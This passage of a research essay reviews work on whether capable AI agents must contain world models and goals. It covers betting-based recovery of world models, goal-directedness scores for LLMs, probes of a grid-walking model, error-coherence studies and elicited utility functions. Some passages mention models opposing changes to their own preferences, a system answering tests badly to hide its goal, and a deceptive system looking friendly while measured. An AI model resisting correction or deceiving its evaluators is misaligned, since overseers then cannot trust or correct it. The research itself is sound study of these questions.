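One commenter doubts that success requires separate modules for modelling and planning. The commenter describes a system that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly revises it. In each round, the system samples several possible models of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to those that fit better. In the long run this should produce the same plan as a system that first worked out what to believe and then planned, but a search of its memory would never find a world model that represented its overall beliefs. The method generally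 needs more computation, and the commenter says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. If so, pressure to save computation, rather than success alone, would explain the separation.

Others looked for things that steer the world without planning. A virus can make people cough worldwide, but not robustly, since people become immune or invent vaccines. If the virus evolves to evade their immunity, the steering is more robust, but it now comes from natural selection and not from any single virus. One participant felt that natural selection has a world model and a planning process only "with caveats", and suspected that these may not be the right concepts. Whether the virus is a counterexample therefore depends on whether we count natural selection as part of the system.

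### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers have proved something about only one of the three parts in Altair's list, the world model. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random. By the theorem's standard, a controller that took the same action in every situation would count as a model, and so would the device that stores "take A".

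Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that has to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

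- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the exact state and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can offer such an agent choices that amount to bets can use its answers to work out approximately how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent.

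For example, suppose we want to find out what a route planner's choices reveal about road A. We tell it to signal and then make ten trips by that road. It can meet the goal in one of two ways: by flashing its lights first and having at most *r* trips arrive on time, or by sounding its horn first and having more than *r* arrive on time. It can't affect how many trips arrive on time, so the best it can do is pick the more probable alternative.

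If A is on time 90% of the time, the chance that at most eight trips out of ten are on time is 26%, so for *r* = 8 the planner sounds its horn. The chance of at most nine is 65%, so for *r* = 9 it flashes its lights. We can see the switch at 9 and infer that A is on time roughly nine times out of ten. More trips give a more precise answer:

| Trips in each bet | Planner switches at *r* = | Share of trips by A that must be on time |
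| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 84% to 93% |
| 100 | 90 | 89.4% to 90.4% |

This assumes that the planner always makes the better bet. For agents that sometimes fail, the theorem guarantees that the error in a probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 10 percentage points at depth 21, about 3 points at depth 201, and 1 point at depth 2,001. An agent that fails often can still have a small error if the goals are deep enough. At depth 2,001, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) has an error of at most 3 points.

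The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one in a thousand trips on a road ends in a crash, then at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 the error could be more than three times that probability. So a highly competent agent may not have learned about a rare disaster.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that broke their assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals no matter how much training data it had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. The method seems to work as long as an agent is good at deep goals on average.

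But they also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

### How much one goal reveals

Researchers can't ask most systems we might worry about to make a thousand unusual bets, so Altair's group has studied how much we can learn from a policy that serves only one objective.

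In 2004, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem that covers a very simple version of this question. Suppose the weather is equally likely to warm or cool a room by two degrees, and a controller can do either as well. If the controller ignores the weather, the final temperature is at least as uncertain as the weather was. If it always does the opposite of the weather, the temperature never changes. The controller has then removed one bit of uncertainty, and its actions must carry at least one bit of information about the weather. In general, every bit of uncertainty that a controller removes, beyond what a controller that ignored the situation could have removed, requires at least one bit of information about the situation.

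Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, extend this kind of reasoning to rewards that accumulate over many steps. Their environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and at first we know nothing about its probabilities. A policy picks one action in each state, so there are *m*^*n* possible policies. They prove that almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and that each policy is the best one in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in *m*^*n*, which is

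*n* × log₂ *m* bits

of information. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits. That is very little, since it takes 1,900 separate numbers to describe all the probabilities in such an environment. By the same reasoning, the device that stores "take A" carries one bit about the roads, namely that A is better than B.

The figure is the same for every reward function that doesn't treat all states alike. So if we know nothing about the environment, we can't learn anything from the policy about which reward it serves. For example, "Take A" could be the policy of a driver who wants to be on time in a city where A is reliable, or of one who wants to be late in a city where A is always jammed.

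Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside a system. They cover only optimal policies that have no memory and see the exact state, and they list the other cases as future work.

### Agents that can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two assumptions from the theorem about many goals, so the agent may choose at random and may see only part of the state. The theorem now requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything.

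Cifuentes, of Dovetail, also found simpler bets that reveal more. We can ask the planner to choose between betting on a run of *r* punctual trips by road A and betting on a single late one. If A is on time 90% of the time, a late trip has a probability of 10%, so a perfect planner will bet on 21 punctual trips in a row (10.9%) but not on 22 (9.8%). This switch alone shows that A's reliability is between about 89.7% and 90.1%. The method with at most *r* trips on time needed 100 trips to give a less precise answer.

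An agent can need a model of a world that it can't see. Suppose that every place looks the same to the planner and it never finds out whether it arrived on time. Since there is no deadline, it can drive around at random until it has made enough trips by road A, so the only decision that matters is its opening bet. To bet well, it needs the right probability. Cifuentes points out that the agent can therefore achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of what really happens, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Adding a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

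An agent needs memory when it has to act on what it saw earlier. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent makes good bets on average over a set of tests. If two histories require clearly different bets, the agent's memory must differ between them. For example, two mornings may look identical from the car, but on one of them the radio reported a crash on road A an hour earlier. A planner that bets well on both mornings must have remembered something from the report. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a set-up closer to Altair's, in which the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to infer this from experience.

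### From a world model to a goal

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Each starts with two of three things (a policy, a goal and a world model) and works out the third:

| What we start with | What we work out | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal and a world model | A policy | Planning |
| A policy and a world model | A goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| A policy and a goal | A world model | Querying the agent with bets |

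This explains why their theorem doesn't show that capable agents have goals of their own. The researcher supplies all the goals, and can infer what the world is like from the agent's choices only because they already know its goal. A planner with no preference about punctuality would pass every test as long as it carried out each request.

The planner that slightly prefers routes past a café could pass too, because a δ of 0.1 lets an agent give up a tenth of the achievable success rate on any request.

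The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model either, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to any policy that meets the conditions, however the policy works. An enormous table with a row for every history and every request would meet them, if somebody filled it in correctly. We could then recover the probabilities from the table's entries, although nothing in the table would predict anything. Garrabrant's longer version leads us to expect this, because whoever filled in the table must have got the information from somewhere. Because the theorem covers such tables, it falls well short of what Wentworth wanted.

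The second row of the comparison is more promising for finding a goal. Richens and colleagues note that fully identifying a reward function requires knowing the best policy in several environments, just as identifying a world model requires several goals. Suppose a planner receives no requests and always picks the road more likely to get a driver there on time. In a single city, a preference for road A or for motorways could also explain its choices. If we keep changing which road is more reliable and which one is the motorway, those explanations fail, while a preference for punctuality still fits the choices.

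In one sense, then, success across many environments does require a goal. If a policy makes the best choices for punctuality in a varied enough set of cities, we can identify punctuality as its goal from those choices, just as we can identify the probabilities from the betting planner's choices. This holds even if nobody supplies a request. If a goal is reliable steering, or whatever best predicts behaviour, this may be all it takes to have one. But it isn't enough if a goal has to be a working part of the system, because we could identify punctuality just as well from a table of the best choices in every city.

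Success across environments also requires more knowledge than success across goals. Richens and colleagues show this by comparing their theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt when the environment changes. Suppose accidents and traffic jams always occur together. A planner can serve any request knowing only that, without knowing which causes the other. But if the police start clearing accidents quickly, the planner has to know whether this will prevent the jams. An agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned about causes, but this is still knowledge about the world, not a ranking of outcomes.

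A researcher could perhaps use the two methods in sequence, first querying a system with bets to recover its world model, then watching what it does when a request leaves several options open, and using the world model to work out which outcomes it favours. This would help with the problem Bellot and colleagues found, that an observer couldn't tell a surprising belief from a surprising goal. But the system would still have to answer the bets honestly. If it had a goal it could serve by answering some of them badly, the researcher would recover the wrong world model and might then infer the wrong goal.

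The choice of tests limits all of these results. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make internal distinctions that its goals never test. Tasks that each come with complete instructions don't test whether the system has a goal of its own. A test could instead state a goal once and then score the system on it for months without repeating it. To do well, the system would have to retain the goal, but it would only need to remember what somebody had asked for.

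## Can ability and effort towards a goal be measured apart?

The theorems about success across many environments assume a system that does well. Real systems often do badly, and a bad result can come from low ability or low effort. A student may hand in a weak essay because they can't write a better one, or because they could but rushed it before class. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish these cases, because it scores a system only on its choices.

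Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the system's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score for acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average score the system's abilities allow. If acting at random would score 10, full use of the system's abilities would score 20, and the system scores 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6.

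If a weaker model can score at most 14 and does so, its goal-directedness is 1, even though it did worse than the other model. A negative value means the system did worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability. For the stone that Rajcic and Søgaard put in the mouse's place, random play and full use of ability give the same score, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

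### Building towers

Nobody can directly observe what a model would score if it used all its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate that score by giving the model a large task and also testing it separately on the smaller tasks that make up the large one. They then calculate how well the model would do on the large task if it did each part as well as it did in the separate tests.

The tasks take place in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model writes an action, such as picking up a block, and receives a description of the result. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm.

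| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Split blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing the possible splits, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Find the best split and build it, although 20% of actions go wrong and 20% of updates include irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a requested pair of towers |
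| Combined | Plan and execute, but with unknown heights | All five |

For example, suppose three blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 cm tall, so the tallest two-block tower is 17.6 cm. To simulate full use of ability, the researchers add an error to each height, drawn from the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. If the errors are −0.6, +0.1 and +0.3, the blocks appear to be 8.4, 8.7 and 8.5 cm tall. The simulated model therefore stacks the second and third blocks, and its tower is only 16.8 cm tall. *R*\* is the average height over 10,000 simulations, and *R*₀ is the height from stacking two blocks at random.

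Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, even though there are only 15 ways to make two towers from five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They also seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure.

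The models often took too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were over 10 cm, taller than any block could be, and the towers it built weren't the best possible.

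Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested pair of towers when they had nothing else to do, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task, but only about as many as their separate abilities predicted, so they scored very high.

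The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also asked them to build a 15-block tower, which kept collapsing at a certain height. Except for the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness were also more persistent at rebuilding it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it", especially with five blocks. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measured ability predicted.

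### Lack of effort or a missing ability

These calculations assume that a model that can do each part of a task can also combine them. But deciding how accurate the measurements need to be for a good tower is also an ability, and none of the subtasks test it. Suppose the model that scored 16 is bad at this, so the most it could score is 17 instead of 20. Its goal-directedness is then 6/7 (0.86) rather than 0.6, although its behaviour is the same.

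Taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort. In a run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then measured the two that were probably the tallest three more times each. It averaged just 2.5 readings per block and built the tallest possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that taking fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't.

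They also partly address the problem of combining abilities. They found from the logs that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the whole task, though on three of the four tasks some models first needed a nudge to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the work themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But the researchers were deciding what to do next, so we can't tell from this check whether the models had been unwilling or unable to organise the work.

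The effect of encouragement is better evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash presumably didn't gain an ability by reading "really go for it", so it must already have been able to do better. But the phrase might also work as a hint that the task needs more measurements than it seems to, so I would be cautious about how much of the gap to call a lack of effort.

 

A model may also fall short because it is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have tuned these models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A score of 0.6 for the given goal doesn't show whether the model was idle or pursuing something else.

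### Measurements on newer models

All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and the test was nearly too easy even in 2025. *GDM paper*, an online comment on the study, notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, and GPT-4 over 70%. The test can therefore show little about whether later models are more goal-directed.

Users can now choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares the settings that various providers offer. These settings make *R*\* harder to define, because a model on a low setting might use everything that setting allows but only a fraction of what it could use on the highest one.

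The closest recent equivalent is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It used benchmarks of separate abilities, such as reasoning and finding relevant information, to predict how well 15 models would carry out customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. It based each prediction on models from other families, then compared it with the model's actual score out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, below the predicted 68.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7, above the predicted 62.7.

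The predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, so Gemini's shortfall stands out more than most of the other gaps. The models' ranking by gap also stayed similar across separate sets of banking tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. But Guo and colleagues compare a model's score with a prediction based on other models' results, not with the model's own best. A positive gap therefore doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 used more than all its ability, and a negative one may reflect an ability that the benchmarks didn't measure, which is the same problem as with combining subtasks.

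Later studies of encouragement have found that prompts can change effort but don't always increase it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model that its task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced its effort and performance, but attempts to motivate it, such as promising a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects.

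In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven newer models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Other models judged the texts without knowing which prompt had produced them. Texts written after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without one.

The researchers then promised that a winning text would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low in earlier choices. Texts written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Yet the rankings predicted about 94% of the model's other choices between outcomes, so a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so direct appeals aren't the only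 influence on effort.

### Walking through a grid

Another way to account for ability is to look inside a model and check whether its mistakes make sense given what it appears to believe. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published.

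The model sees a grid as text, with letters for its own position and the goal, and symbols for walls and open squares. It chooses one step at a time and has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Arghal and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes. They showed the model the whole grid because it did badly when part was hidden. Even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, which made it hard to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

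On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's steps were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. We would expect this from a model that heads for the goal. But if the starts and goals were already in random places, a habit of going right would help on some grids as much as it hurt on others, so it might not show up in the averages.

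Next, the researchers put a locked door in the way, so that the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then they removed the door but left the key, which made the key worthless, rather like the food in a devaluation test. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key, or roughly one move in fifty overall.

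In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with the roughly half expected if it ignored the key. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before opening a door. We can predict nearly all of the model's moves in the grid without a door by assuming it is heading for the goal, and adding a slight attraction to keys improves the prediction. This attraction resembles the route planner's weak preference for roads that pass a café. It could be a habit or a weak goal, and we can't tell which from these runs.

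### The map inside the model

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict specific information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It located the model and the goal only roughly and often marked several neighbouring squares too, but its best guesses were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. Other probes predicted the model's upcoming moves.

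| What the probes recovered | Before the model reasoned | After it reasoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of the squares | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. For sequences of five or more moves, the probes did better before the model reasoned than after. They recovered 7.3% of five-move sequences exactly, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the whole grid and a vague plan, and to end with clearer information about its next step.

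The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had recovered, and 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to separate mistakes from indifference, but the recovered map isn't a very good guide to the information the model has. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explains them better than the map does. Moves that were not optimal on the map were usually optimal on the real grid (61% to 87% of the time, depending on the grid's size), so the model evidently had information that the probe didn't recover.

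Some of the 57.9% may also be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so many random mistakes will count as good moves on a slightly wrong map. The researchers got a better match when they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as good.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

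A probe can recover information that a network contains but doesn't use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example. They trained tiny networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing this information from the place where the probe found it had little effect on the networks' accuracy. Cutting a single link to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link cost about one point. (Further tests suggested that the networks do use the depth information in deciding where to look, so it wasn't entirely idle.)

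Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Replacing some of the models' internal signals changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those signals. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They found that researchers have to intervene on a model to learn which of the features behind such a probe affect the model's behaviour.

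Arghal and colleagues did intervene, by taking pairs of grids with different best moves, copying internal activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the model's move changed. The move changed in none of 456 attempts when they replaced the activity in a single layer, but it always changed when they replaced the activity in all layers at once. The information may be spread across layers, as they suggest. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the all-layer result doesn't show that the model uses the particular map that the probe recovered.

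A follow-up by some of the same researchers strengthens the objection. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a grid with a key and a door. A probe could identify the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned, but only 13.1% of the time afterwards. Yet the model's moves fitted the recovered beliefs better after reasoning. Part of this improvement may be automatic, because a vaguer belief about the model's location makes the four directions look more alike.

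In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. Editing the internal activity that the probes could read gave the researchers little control over the model's moves. Swapping in the written reasoning from a different decision gave them much more control, and the moves followed the new text. The model's reasoning text may therefore be a better place than its internal map to look for what steers it.

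### Knowing where a goal is

Even if a better probe found the exact position of the goal square, and changing this information reliably changed the model's moves, it wouldn't follow that the model had the goal of reaching that square. A model that had to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. If a goal is a working part of the system, something must also represent reaching the square as worthwhile.

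Okcu and colleagues take a step towards finding this by estimating how much the model seemed to value each situation in the grid. They fitted these values to its moves using its internal activity. In new situations, the values predicted 45.2% of its moves after it had reasoned and 29.2% when it had to move without reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. So the values capture something about what the model is aiming for, but they fail to predict more than half of its moves, even though "it is heading for the goal" describes its behaviour well.

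A more direct experiment would keep the grid the same and change the request, asking the model to reach the marked square, avoid it, or count the walls. A probe for the square's position should give the same result each time. If something else in the network changed with the request, and altering it changed where the model went, that would be a much better candidate for the goal.

It would still be a given goal, though, because it came from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limit. Finding goals that models choose unasked requires tests whose prompts leave them something to choose.

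## Do more capable models show more signs of goals of their own?

If Soares is right that success at long tasks goes with wanting things, models should show more signs of wanting now that they are much better at such tasks.

Part of the prediction comes true automatically. By Soares's definition, a model that overcomes more obstacles on the way to a working program wants a working program more than its predecessors did. But that goal came from the user who asked for the program. Soares also expected a system trained to achieve one thing to end up wanting other things that tend to go with it. To test that, we have to look for outcomes that models favour or pursue without being asked.

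### Consistent and random errors

If a model had a goal that conflicted with its task, its failures might all point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' failures are. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

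For example, suppose that two models repeatedly write a program that has to pass ten tests. One model always passes the same nine tests and fails the tenth. The other fails each test on one attempt in ten, at random. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect result splits as follows:

| | Always fails the same test | Fails each test one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
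| Error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias² | 0.1 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

The models fail equally often, but only the first one's failures look like the work of something that is consistently aiming elsewhere.

Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software projects. They used similar calculations for multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In summer 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from China. They generally took at least 30 samples per question.

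The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their mistakes tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy.

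The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues take all this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing goals nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

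### What the errors can't show

This method can only detect a goal that makes a model fail. The route planner that always heads for motorways makes perfectly consistent errors in cities where the motorway is the slower road, and the method would find them. In cities where the motorway is always faster, the planner makes no avoidable errors, so the method would find nothing. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, raises a more worrying version of this problem, in which a deceptive system looks friendly while people are measuring it.

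RobertM also objects that the measure ignores how large the errors are. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all of its error is random, but it hardly makes any errors. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would probably differ from one run to the next. That may be true of the rare failures, but the model reaches its target almost every time, so by Soares's definition it wants that target very strongly. Random errors on long tasks are therefore compatible with his prediction.

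Some commenters doubt that the results tell us much even about failures. One calls the main finding trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason to expect those mistakes to be more consistent. This objection is too quick, at least for the coding measure, where more random mistakes don't automatically mean a higher score. A model that fails every test half the time at random has an error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores only 0.5, while the model that failed one time in ten scored 0.9.

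*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection, which concerns the comparison between shorter and longer attempts. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Randomness can also be the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random, with equal probability. Another commenter points out that the measure could count such play as highly incoherent, however good it is.

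One commenter gives a reason to take the results seriously anyway. If skills carry over to new situations better than the intended goal does, as many people who worry about AI expect, a failing model should competently pursue the wrong thing, like a program that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. Errors with no consistent direction are some evidence against that expectation. I think the argument is sound but the evidence is weak, because science questions and software bugs give a model few chances to pursue a different goal.

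After the criticism, a member of the team wrote that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which was whether errors agree across samples. In their revised summary, they also acknowledged that the method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. The study is therefore mainly about how models fail at goals they are given.

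### Preferences that nobody requested

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer when no answer is correct. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

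They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and each has a spread of 0.5, the gap is 1.4 standard deviations, and the model should choose the better outcome about 92% of the time.

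More capable models fitted such functions better. They also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the trader who pays to swap fruit in a circle. Coin-toss answers would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance, so the models could have failed this test.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, and they tended to value situations for what they lead to. If one situation has a 70% chance of ending well and another only 20%, a model that values the ending should value the first situation correspondingly more. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

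Two of the results are closer to signs that a model has goals of its own. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. A system that defended its goal against replacement would presumably answer this way, but Mazeika and colleagues say they haven't shown that models actively resist changes.

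The best-known results are the exchange rates between lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is 2.3, one life in Japan then has the same utility as ten in the United States. This is roughly the rate they found for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Presumably no developer intended it, so if it is a real preference, the model may well have acquired it by accident.

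### Varying the options and the context

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 of the original outcomes into ladders of seven steps, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative if it chose each step at least as often as the step below it.

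On average, models passed only 59.5% of the time, even though they nearly always ranked the steps correctly when comparing them with each other. Larger models didn't consistently do better:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made more difference than size in this family. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best of all the models, at 80.1%.

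The test is strict, though. A model fails if it chooses one step in 10 of 20 trials and the next step in 9, but passes if it always rejects all seven steps, because the rate at which it chooses them never falls. The test therefore probably favors decisive models as well as consistent ones. This would explain why a version of GLM-4.5 that was not trained as an assistant passed only 10.1% of the time, although a steady trend fitted its choices about as well as any other model's. Ajayi and colleagues found real contradictions, but their results are compatible with the rough overall ordering that Mazeika and colleagues reported. They also point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

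*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) raises a different challenge. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Their overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

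When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was given no context or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

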